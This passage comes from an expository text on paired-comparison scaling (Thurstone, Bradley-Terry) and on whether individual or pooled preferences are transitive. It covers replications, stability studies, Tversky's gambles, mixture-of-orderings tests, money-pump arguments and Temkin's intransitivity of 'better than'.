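Thurstone had one set of answers from each of 266 students, so to apply the equation he had to assume that an offence's seriousness varies from student to student as it would from day to day for one student. He called this a "weak point in the argument". He defended the assumption by noting that the proportions did not form the pattern expected if opinions were spread evenly over a range, and that the predicted proportions matched the observed ones fairly well.

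A good fit is weak evidence on this point, because the pooled answers in Borg's study also fitted well even though 69% of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups. In his later essay, Thurstone said that the bell curve was almost certainly wrong for some subjects, such as people's liking for oysters or artichokes. He proposed applying it only to the repeated answers of individuals. A researcher could then find out whether opinion in the group forms one cluster or two. This method seems safer for values like equality and liberty, but it requires asking everyone the same questions several times.

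Other critics objected to the bell curve even for individuals. Adams and Messick, in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, cite the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who called the assumption "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". He complained that the data contain only choices, and that the equal units of distance come entirely from an assumption nobody seemed able to test. Thurstone had argued that one can test the assumption, because a single set of positions has to account for all the comparisons, and the wrong curve would produce visible errors. This test can distinguish between very different curves. It helps much less with similar curves, though choosing between those rarely changes the scores much.

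### What replications found

Several researchers repeated Thurstone's study with later groups of students. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, reviews the early replications. Coombs, who collected his data in 1966, found a ranking broadly like Thurstone's, except that rape had fallen to second place and students judged the other sexual offences less serious relative to property crimes and violence. In a 1977 replication, Krus and colleagues found that sexual offences had fallen further.

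About seventy years after the first study, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the original 171 pairs and definitions to 260 students. Homicide now came first, as it had in 1966, and vagrancy was still last. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.51, so the 1927 scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones, though Stone considered the similarity remarkable. The method still produced usable scales even though the opinions it measured had changed considerably.

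Trynes also ran two studies in New Zealand. In the first, 78 students and army personnel compared ten crimes, each described by a single word, and their ranking resembled one from an earlier study in which people had given each crime a number. In the second, 51 people compared milder and more severe versions of the same crimes, each described in a sentence or two. A crime's score rose and fell systematically with the harm described. A score for a one-word label is therefore hard to apply to a particular case, and so, probably, is a score for "liberty".

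### The Bradley–Terry model

Many researchers now use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the bell curve with a similar curve that has a simpler formula. It takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. If sA and sB are the scores of two items, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(sA − sB)).

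The difference between two values' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. If 70% of people choose A over B, the odds are 70/30, or 2.33, and the logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. The model therefore predicts a 70–30 split whenever two scores differ by 0.85.

We can also give each item a strength, v = e^s. The formula then becomes vA/(vA + vB), so an item with twice the strength of another beats it two times in three. This version is linked to Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what other options are available.

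Suppose people choose among three values, and 40% pick equality, 29% liberty and 31% security. If the axiom holds, removing security leaves the odds between the other two at 40 to 29, so equality would get 40/69 of the choices, or 58%. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so the three shares serve as strengths and the pairwise choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The axiom is least plausible when some items are close substitutes. If the researcher adds "fairness" to the list, most of the people who pick it would probably otherwise have picked equality. Equality's share of the choices would then fall relative to liberty's, even though nobody had changed their mind about those two.

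### Fitting the scores

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item's expected number of wins under these scores equals its actual number of wins.

In the three-value example, each pair has a hundred answers. Equality beats liberty 70 times and security 45 times, for 115 wins. Security has 95 wins and liberty has 90. Zermelo's procedure starts each value at a strength of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the strengths. A value's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of comparisons between the two values, divided by their combined current strengths. For equality, the first step gives 115/(100/2 + 100/2), or 1.15. The same step gives liberty 0.90 and security 0.95. After a few more rounds the strengths settle, and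 their logarithms are the scores.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) compares conventions for choosing among these equivalent sets of scores. Here the scores must sum to zero, which gives about 0.20 for equality, −0.07 for security and −0.13 for liberty.

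### When no finite scores exist

Neither model handles unanimous answers well. If everyone judges homicide more serious than vagrancy, Thurstone's x is infinite. Near-unanimous answers are also a problem, because a small change in the proportion changes the score a lot. As Trynes explains, going from 98% to 99% changes x by 0.27, while going from 50% to 51% changes it by only 0.025. A common recommendation is to treat proportions below 2% or above 98% as missing, but this discards the pairs on which people agree most.

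The Bradley–Terry model can cope with some unanimous pairs. Lester Ford showed in 1957 exactly when it has a single set of finite scores. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* explains, the scores exist if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, with each item in the chain having beaten the next at least once. If not, some group of items never loses to the rest, and moving that group further ahead can always improve the model's fit. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that some fitted probabilities then go to 0 or 1, and they give a procedure for analysing the data anyway.

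*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the items through questions isn't enough to guarantee finite scores. Suppose Anna answers each of the three pairs once, and puts equality above liberty, liberty above security, and equality above security. All three values are linked, but equality never loses, so she has no finite scores. If her answers had formed a cycle, each value would have one win and one loss, and all three scores would be zero. Both models infer the distances between values from how much the answers vary, so if a perfectly consistent person answers each question once, her answers give the order of her values but not the distances between them.

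More answers usually solve the problem, provided that every preference has some chance of going the other way. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower limit on the chance that every compared pair has at least one answer in each direction, which is more than Ford's condition needs. If there are three items and the strongest beats the weakest 90% of the time, then with a hundred answers per pair, the chance that any pair has answers in only one direction is below 1 in 6,000. With twenty, the formula only guarantees that this chance is below 73%. This is one reason why scores are harder to obtain for a single person than for a population.

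### Testing the model on three values

The fitted scores for equality, liberty and security exist and are easy to calculate, but they describe the answers badly.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Equality over liberty | 70% | 58% |
| Liberty over security | 60% | 48% |
| Equality over security | 45% | 57% |

The model puts two of the three majorities on the wrong side. Any set of scores must get at least one of them wrong, because three scores always fall into an order and the majorities form a cycle. The order equality, liberty, security would reverse only the majority for security over equality. The fitted scores also reverse the majority for liberty over security, because security has 95 wins in total and liberty has 90. All three misses are about 12 points, and they all go the same way round the cycle, so the scores understate equality over liberty, liberty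 over security and security over equality by the same amount. (Least-squares scores, which are useful for analysing cycles, separate out this circular part explicitly.)

You can also test the model without fitting it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of equality over security must equal the odds of equality over liberty times the odds of liberty over security. In the example, that is 70/30 × 60/40 = 3.5, so 78% should prefer equality to security, but only 45% do. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that scores can reproduce the preference probabilities exactly if and only if each item can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two items' numbers.

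Sampling error could also cause a mismatch, so researchers compare the misses with what chance would produce. One standard test squares each miss, divides it by the variance expected for that proportion, and adds up the results. Here the total is 16.6. The model describes the three proportions with two independent score differences, which leaves one degree of freedom. If the model were true, a total above 3.84 would occur in only 5% of surveys, and a total of at least 16.6 in about one in 20,000. The test treats all 300 answers as independent, which is doubtful because each person gave three, but the evidence against the model is strong.

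A hundred answers per pair were too few to establish the 60% and 55% majorities, and therefore the cycle. They were still enough to reject the model, which requires much more than the absence of a cycle. If 51% had preferred equality to security, the majorities would have formed a consistent ordering, but 51% would still have been far below the 78% the model requires.

Some measures of fit would not reveal any of this. The psychologist William Revelle warns in the documentation for his software that the usual measure of fit for Thurstone's model is almost perfect even when the data are a hundred random rankings. It compares the squared errors with the squares of the proportions. Random rankings produce proportions near one half, so if a model predicts one half everywhere, its errors are small relative to the proportions. The three-value example would score above 0.9 out of 1 on this measure.

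Changing the curve would not make the scores account for the cycle either. Thurstone's model with equal fluctuations predicts 59%, 48% and 57% for the same three pairs. Butler and Whelan discuss extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow for ties or for an advantage to the item that comes first, but these still give each item a single score and so leave the cycle unexplained.

### What the scores mean when the model is false

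Researchers often fit the Bradley–Terry model without checking whether it holds, especially when they use human preferences to train AI systems. Pukdee and colleagues work out what the fit produces. If the model is true, then with enough data the fit recovers the correct preference probabilities for the pairs people compared. If it is false, the fit settles on the scores whose predictions have the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. This divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another, and the average gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often.

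When every pair has the same number of answers, the model's scores rank the values by total wins, as the voting rule known as the Borda count does. In the example, equality has the highest score because it won 115 of its 200 comparisons, even though 55 of the hundred people preferred security to equality. For predicting what this town would choose between those two values, the relevant figure is the 55%, not the scores.

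The scores also depend on how often the researcher asks each question relative to the others. Suppose a thousand people answer the question about security and equality, a hundred answer each of the other two questions, and every percentage stays the same. The fitted scores become about 0.13 for security, 0.00 for equality and −0.13 for liberty. Security moves from second place to first, although no one's preferences have changed. If the model were true, asking one question more often would only have made the scores more precise.

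## Do inconsistent answers reveal inconsistent preferences?

People's answers can be inconsistent because they change their minds or because their preferences form a cycle. If Anna chooses equality over liberty on fourteen days and liberty over equality on six, she is changing her mind. Her preferences would form a cycle if, at a single moment, she preferred equality to liberty, liberty to security and security to equality. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that researchers have often mistaken changes of mind for cycles.

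Answers that change over time don't imply cyclic preferences, or the reverse. Someone who wavers about every pair may still give answers that form a clear ranking each time she is asked. Someone else may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time, and a researcher who checked only whether her answers were stable would miss the cycle.

### How often people change their answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the most detailed evidence on moral questions. Participants chose online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the paper's two studies, each patient's profile gave the years of life the transplant would add, the hours of work possible afterwards, time on the waiting list, number of elderly dependents and weight category.

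Participants made sixty of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial, appeared in every session (twice per session in the larger study). The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make the repeated cases harder to recognise.

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, but many dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. They define a person's stability on a case as the share of her answers that favored the patient she chose more often. Average stability was at least 99% on the easy cases and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial cases in the larger study. In that study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated case.

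According to the abstract, instability on controversial cases was around 10% to 18%. In the detailed results, it was about 10% to 14% for the four cases that divided participants. The researchers had expected two other cases to be controversial, but participants agreed on them more than planned, and instability on those was only about 5% or 6%.

These figures make people look steadier than they are, because stability can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin on twenty occasions would appear about 59% stable on average. The chance that two answers from the same person differ is easier to interpret. The reported averages and spreads imply that it was roughly one in five for the controversial cases in the larger study.

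In one of those cases, participants chose between a patient who would gain ten years, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, and a patient who would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three. The answers split 53 to 47. If each participant had chosen the first patient with probability 0.53 each time, average stability would have been about 60%, but it was 86%. Most of the split therefore came from participants disagreeing with each other, as in the town of firm views, though some came from participants who wavered.

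### Why they change

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the same case, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it, and the other two controversial cases showed the same pattern. The number of features to compare doesn't explain much either. In one of the easy cases, the patients differed on all five features, and participants' answers were still 99% stable.

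Difficulty is a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers, with a weight for each feature, and used the weights to give every patient a score. On the controversial cases, participants' answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). We would expect this if small influences can tip a close decision. However, the researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated cases. Switching often on a case would have pulled the two patients' scores together, so part of the correlation may come from the method.

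A person who switches between two patients may not have changed her mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between the patients can choose either one without changing how she decides. They add that the patients themselves are unlikely to be indifferent to the choice.

A further analysis used a separate statistical model for each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions by the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time. This comparison probably understates how much people agree with themselves, because each single-session model was trained on at most sixty answers, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different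 sessions agreed only about 88% of the time.

Other studies have found changes of a similar size or larger. Boerstler and colleagues cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but that gap could be due to chance in a sample this small. Some of the disagreements may have come from people switching to "about the same", which was also an option. Choices between chatbot replies are also weak evidence of how stable people's values are.

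### How a slip becomes a cycle

Changes like these can produce cycles in the answers of someone with an ordinary ranking. Suppose Anna ranks equality first, liberty second and security third, and each of her answers has an independent chance e of going against this ranking. Her answers form a cycle if only the one on equality and security goes against her ranking, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if only the other two do, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e).

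If a hundred people without cyclical preferences each answered the three questions once, with a 10% chance of a slip on each answer, about nine would produce cycles. If they all answered at random, about twenty-five would.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is, as Regenwetter and colleagues explain, because one stray answer can create many cycles or none. Suppose a person ranks twenty values and gives a single answer that contradicts her ranking. If the two values are neighbours in the ranking, the answer creates no cycle. If they are two places apart, it creates one. If she puts her lowest value above her highest, it creates eighteen cycles of three values, because each value in between forms a cycle with those two.

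### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Since single answers are unreliable, many researchers test whether preference probabilities are consistent. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. There are three common standards for how often they should then choose A over C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least half the time.
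- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger of the other two.

If people choose A over B with probability 0.70 and B over C with probability 0.60, they must choose A over C with probability at least 0.50 under weak stochastic transitivity, 0.60 under the moderate version and 0.70 under the strong version. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong version because the gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

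The weaker versions of stochastic transitivity allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of job offers that differ in salary, location and work-life balance. People may choose erratically between two offers even when one is much better, because there is so much to weigh up. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out, since it assumes that a larger difference in value always makes the choice more reliable.

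### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences is in the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His main experiment used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Regenwetter and colleagues later repeated it with equivalent prizes in 2007 dollars. Their first gamble, a, gave a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00. Each of the next four raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by $1.40, so the last, e, gave an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40.

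Tversky chose gambles like these because they might lead people into a cycle. Participants saw the chances of winning as sectors of a wheel, on which 7/24 and 8/24 are hard to tell apart. A person comparing neighbouring gambles might therefore ignore the chances and choose the larger prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference between 7/24 and 11/24 is obvious, so when she compares a with e she might go by the chances and choose e.

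Tversky screened eighteen volunteers and kept the eight who seemed prone to this pattern. Each made all ten comparisons twenty times and had to pick one gamble each time, with other gambles in between to stop them from remembering their answers. Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, and he concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences.

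Iverson and Falmagne (1985) showed that Tversky's statistical test was wrong. Majorities in a sample can form a cycle even when the true probabilities do not. In the extreme case, where a person chooses at random between each pair of three gambles, her majorities will form a cycle about a quarter of the time (ignoring ties), however many times she repeats each choice. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the standard reference distribution for this type of test does not apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie at the edge of what the inequalities allow. With the correct distribution, only one of the violations he reported was statistically significant.

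The correction received little attention. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over twenty years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson (2005) later reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods, which compare how well rival models account for the same results, and found that Tversky's conclusion did better than the alternatives they considered. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that those alternatives did not include the model they favour.

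### The adviser who picks the nearest room

Regenwetter and colleagues also have a more basic objection to Tversky's approach, which would apply even if all his violations were real. They imagine a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Out of thirty offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre twenty times each. Her majority choices form a cycle, and Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

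She explains that she always picks the place closest to where she has been teaching. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, and the library is the next closest. On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library, with the coffee shop next, and on Fridays across from the coffee shop, with the alumni centre next. Each day she has a complete ranking by distance, which can't contain a cycle. The cycle appears only when Jim combines answers from different days.

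Her choices follow a mixture of orderings, meaning that every answer comes from some transitive ranking, but the ranking can differ between occasions. The same model describes a group of people who each have one fixed ranking. In such a group, majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore tests whether the majority choices can be ranked, and the result may be no evidence of whether the person can rank the options at any given moment.

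The mixture model still rules some things out. Take the three claims that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A ranking can agree with at most two of them, and it must agree with at least one. Whatever mixture of rankings people have, the average number of claims they agree with must lie between one and two:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

These limits are called the triangle inequalities. The adviser's three probabilities of 2/3 add up to exactly 2, so she is just within them. Regenwetter et al. contrast her with a colleague who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. He comfortably satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But he picks C over A 30% of the time, so his total is 2.1, and no mixture of rankings can produce his choices. He would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time to be within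 the limits.

In a forced-choice study with up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequalities. With six or more options, the probabilities must also satisfy further conditions.

### Testing the old data again

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to data from earlier studies, many of them designed to elicit cycles. Of the 107 data sets that pooled many people's answers, twelve fell outside the limits, four of them by a statistically significant margin. Chance alone could produce about that many significant results in 107 tests at the 5% level.

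Pooled answers are weak evidence about individuals, though. If half of a group held one cycle and the other half held the reverse, every pair would split evenly and the mixture model would fit perfectly. Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on these results for a different reason. Some of the studies may not have kept a person's answers independent of each other.

The data on individuals are more informative. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice proportions outside the limits, but only one by a statistically significant margin. Tversky had picked these people for being prone to cycles, so the result supports his conclusion much less than his paper suggests. Counting violations would have been misleading here as well. One participant broke six of the twenty triangle inequalities for five gambles, but each so slightly that chance could easily explain all six together. Another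 broke only one, and the evidence against the model was somewhat stronger, though still not significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students, without screening them, for their own experiment. They used the updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set in which all the gambles had the same expected value, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student made 818 choices, including twenty for each pair in each set. Only one student broke the limits significantly, in both sets of cash gambles. This student's answers contained 29 individual cycles in one set and 46 in the other, while some students whose answers fitted the model had as many as 55.

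To check that their test could detect violations, they simulated data from a thousand sets of probabilities drawn at random from outside the limits, and the test rejected the model for about 77% of them. That rate may not apply to people with cyclic preferences, whose probabilities need not resemble random ones. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but gives the opposite answer by mistake a third of the time. Her probabilities are all 2/3, like the adviser's, so she passes. If she makes mistakes a quarter of the time, her probabilities total 2.25, which is over the limit. But with twenty answers per pair, the excess is only about one and a half standard errors, so the test would often miss her cycle.

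The reanalysis shows that ordinary changes of mind could explain nearly all of these data. It doesn't show that the participants had no cyclic preferences, and Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. They favor the transitive model because it is simpler and rules out more possible results.

### Replies and later tests

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who has run many tests of transitivity, replied in 2011 that the totals for each pair leave out the most useful evidence, the combination of answers a person gives together. He also objected to the assumption that one person's repeated answers are independent.

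The adviser's figures show why combinations of answers matter. Another adviser might hold the full cycle on half of all days and, on the other half, one of the three rankings that agree with only one link of the cycle, each equally often. She would then choose in the direction of each link with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 2/3. Her totals would match those of the adviser who picks the nearest room, even though she is intransitive half the time. Jim could tell the two advisers apart by asking about all three pairs on the same day, several times over. If an adviser gave the same cycle each time, slips would be an unlikely explanation.

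*Transitive in Our Preferences, but Transitive in Different Ways* (Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014) concludes that no single account of changing answers fits everyone. Some people seem to have one ranking and make mistakes, while others seem to have rankings that change. A researcher who assumes the same explanation for everyone will therefore misdescribe some respondents.

In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) looked at individual patterns of answers about public budgets. They asked people in Israel how they would ideally divide a budget between three areas, and then had them compare other divisions. In one part of the study, 76 people compared every pair within four groups of three budgets. In one group, each budget gave 80% to one area and 10% to each of the others. The other three groups contained the same budgets moved a quarter, half or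 three-quarters of the way towards the person's own ideal.

Of the 76 people, 69 (91%) gave transitive answers within every group. If they had all answered at random, only about 24 would have done so. In one of the cycles that Amster and colleagues report, a participant chose a 25–50–25 split over 42–32–26, 42–32–26 over 25–32–43, and 25–32–43 over 25–50–25. Since people answered each question only once, we can't tell whether this cycle reflected stable preferences or a slip. The researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks, so the 91% applies to fairly careful respondents.

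Far fewer people, 26 of the 76, ranked the three budgets in the same order in all four groups. Amster and colleagues treat changes in the order as a failure of one mathematical assumption about how people value budgets, not of transitivity. Someone might prefer the budget that favours schools when the alternatives are extreme, but the one that favours hospitals when all three are close to her ideal.

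People look less consistent when the test is more demanding. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which each person repeatedly divided money between three uncertain outcomes, at widely varying prices. Only 20 of the 154 participants made choices that were perfectly consistent with a single stable ranking of the possible divisions. But each person could choose any affordable division, so slightly different choices on two occasions might produce a contradiction. For at least two-thirds of participants, the contradictions disappear if we ignore differences worth up to a tenth of the budget. The test also assumes that each person has one ranking throughout, so it would count the adviser who picks the nearest room as inconsistent.

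### Disagreement that looks like difficulty

Differences between people can also explain failures of strong stochastic transitivity. Si uses results from a snack experiment in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% KitKat over fruit snacks. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. One possible reason for the shortfall is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit.

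It is also possible that nobody found any comparison difficult. Si gives a population of people with fixed rankings who would produce exactly these figures:

- 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks third;
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, KitKat second and M&M's third;
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, M&M's second and KitKat third;
- 3% rank KitKat first, fruit snacks second and M&M's third.

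In one experiment, most people preferred KitKat to M&M's, but 39% ranked fruit snacks above both, so KitKat's lead over fruit snacks was small. Si reanalysed this experiment and another on judging how similar images are. In both, differences between people explained the failures of strong stochastic transitivity better than differences in how hard the comparisons were. The pooled percentages therefore give no good reason to think some comparisons were harder than others, though this does not show that the comparisons were easy.

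Disagreement between people can't explain every set of figures, however. If the three figures had been 90%, 90% and 60%, no population of people with fixed rankings could have produced them, because at least 80% would have to prefer the first snack to the last. But one person could have produced them if they found the last comparison especially hard.

### The three values again

In the invented town, 70% prefer equality to liberty, 60% prefer liberty to security, and 45% prefer equality to security. The table shows what the last figure would have to be to meet each standard, both with the first two figures as given and with both at 90%.

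| Standard | Required when the others are 70% and 60% | Required when both are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60% | At least 90% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% | At least 90% |
| Mixture of orderings | At least 30% | At least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 78% | 99% |

The town's answers violate all three versions of stochastic transitivity, but they fit the mixture of orderings. The following hundred people, all with transitive preferences, would give exactly the answers in the survey.

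| Ranking, from most to least important | People |
|---|---|
| Equality, liberty, security | 35 |
| Security, equality, liberty | 30 |
| Liberty, security, equality | 20 |
| Equality, security, liberty | 5 |
| Liberty, equality, security | 5 |
| Security, liberty, equality | 5 |

The 35, the 30 and one group of 5 put equality above liberty, for a total of 70. The 35, the 20 and another group of 5 put liberty above security, for a total of 60. The 30, the 20 and the remaining group of 5 put security above equality, for a total of 55. The town's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though no resident's own preferences do.

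Other populations would also fit. If everyone is transitive, 85 people must hold one of the first three rankings in the table and 15 must hold one of the others, but the split within each set can vary. Anywhere from 30 to 45 people could rank equality first, liberty second and security third.

The residents' own preferences don't have to be transitive. Suppose 55 people hold the same cycle as the town, 30 hold the reverse cycle, 10 rank equality, security, liberty, and 5 rank equality, liberty, security. The survey would again find 70%, 60% and 55%. These percentages are compatible with any number of residents with cyclical preferences from 0 to 85.

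With only three items, passing the test for a mixture of orderings is weak evidence, because three percentages picked at random would pass two times in three. Even if 70% of the town had preferred security to equality, with the other two figures unchanged, a population of people with transitive preferences could still have produced the results.

Each resident in this survey answered all three questions, so if the researcher keeps each person's answers together, she can count how many people gave each ranking and how many gave a cycle. Some of the cycles will be slips, and some of the rankings may be too, so she would need to ask the same people the same questions again to see which patterns they repeat. If she has published only the three percentages, nobody else can do any of this.

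## What should be done with a cycle?

Suppose Anna says she prefers equality to liberty, liberty to security, and security to equality, and she gives the same answers every time a researcher asks. The cycle is then probably not due to a slip or a change of mind. The researcher could treat it as an error and correct it, or report it as Anna's actual view. The right choice depends partly on whether a person can reasonably have such preferences.

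### The money-pump argument

The best-known argument against cyclical preferences is that they leave a person open to exploitation. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic choosing between three jobs in 1955. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. She prefers the higher title when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. She therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

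She starts with a contract for the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, $20 more to swap that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

To get from this story to the conclusion that her preferences are irrational, the argument needs four premises:

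1. She has all three preferences at the same time and keeps them throughout the trading.
2. She prefers each job by some margin, so she would pay at least a small amount to get it.
3. She responds to each offer by choosing what she prefers among the outcomes she can still reach.
4. If a person's preferences lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew every offer in advance, those preferences are irrational.

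A common objection is that someone who knew every offer in advance would see the trap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, agree that she could escape the usual version. Suppose only the last swap costs money. She knows that if she accepts the second offer, the associate professorship, she will then pay to swap it for the full one. That would leave her with the full professorship minus the fee, and she prefers the assistant professorship to that. So she makes the first swap, refuses the second and pays nothing.

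Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then describe a series of offers that takes money even from someone who plans ahead. The academic again holds the full professorship, and accepting any offer ends the trading. The dean first offers to let her keep her contract for $20. If she refuses, he offers the associate professorship for free, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship for free. She would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would leave her with the assistant professorship. She prefers the associate professorship to that, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with the associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship minus $20, so she pays the $20, even though she could have kept the contract for free by refusing all three offers.

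She could also escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. This conflicts with the third premise, because at the last offer she would have to turn down a job she prefers to her own. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the premise and argues that sticking to plans in this way has its own problems. But people do sometimes keep resolutions against their later preferences, and the dean can't exploit anyone who does so, even if her preferences are still cyclic.

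She might also say that paying $20 for a contract she could have kept for free is a different outcome from simply having the contract and $20 less, and that she likes the first outcome less than the associate professorship. Gustafsson replies that if people could redescribe outcomes without limit, no series of choices would count as irrational, so he allows only distinctions that it is rational to care about. This seems fair, but people who accept cyclical preferences may disagree with him about which distinctions qualify.

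Nobody can sell Anna a swap of liberty for equality, so for values the money-pump argument has to show more than a risk of losing money. Some proponents treat the hypothetical exploitation as a sign of an underlying inconsistency, as the online essay *a confusion about preference orderings* notes. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that a person can avoid exploitation without fixing whatever is irrational about her preferences, and that a newer version of the argument, which doesn't spread the trades over time, has the same weakness. If he is right, the money pump may illustrate what is wrong with a cycle but doesn't explain it.

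The argument is also about one person's preferences. Suppose the council of the invented town put every swap to a majority vote, and residents considered each vote in isolation. Fifty-five would vote to replace an equality budget with a security budget, sixty to replace the security budget with a liberty budget, and about seventy to pay a small fee to return to the equality budget. The town would lose money even if every resident had a consistent ranking.

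### Can "better than" form a cycle?

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that one outcome can really be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. If they are right, Anna's cyclical preferences might be correct.

Their best-known examples are about pain. Most people think two years of slightly milder pain are worse than a year of torture. Four years of even milder pain seem worse still, and so on. Eventually the pain is only a mild ache that lasts an extremely long time, and many people think this is better than the year of torture. Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most when two pains are about equally intense, but intensity matters most when we compare torture with a mild ache.

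The philosopher John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive because of what it means, just as "taller than" is. Rachels and Temkin could answer that this assumes goodness works like height, which they deny.

Questioning the judgements themselves may be more effective. Suppose each step makes the pain 10% less intense and twice as long, and a mild ache is a thousandth as intense as torture. Getting from a year of torture to a mild ache takes 66 steps, so the ache lasts 2^66 years, which is more than five billion times the age of the universe. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a pain that long. People may also ignore small differences in intensity when they compare neighbouring pains, as Tversky's participants may have ignored small differences in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores all 66 differences has ignored the whole difference in intensity between torture and a mild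 ache. This casts doubt on the examples, although it doesn't prove that "better than" is always transitive.

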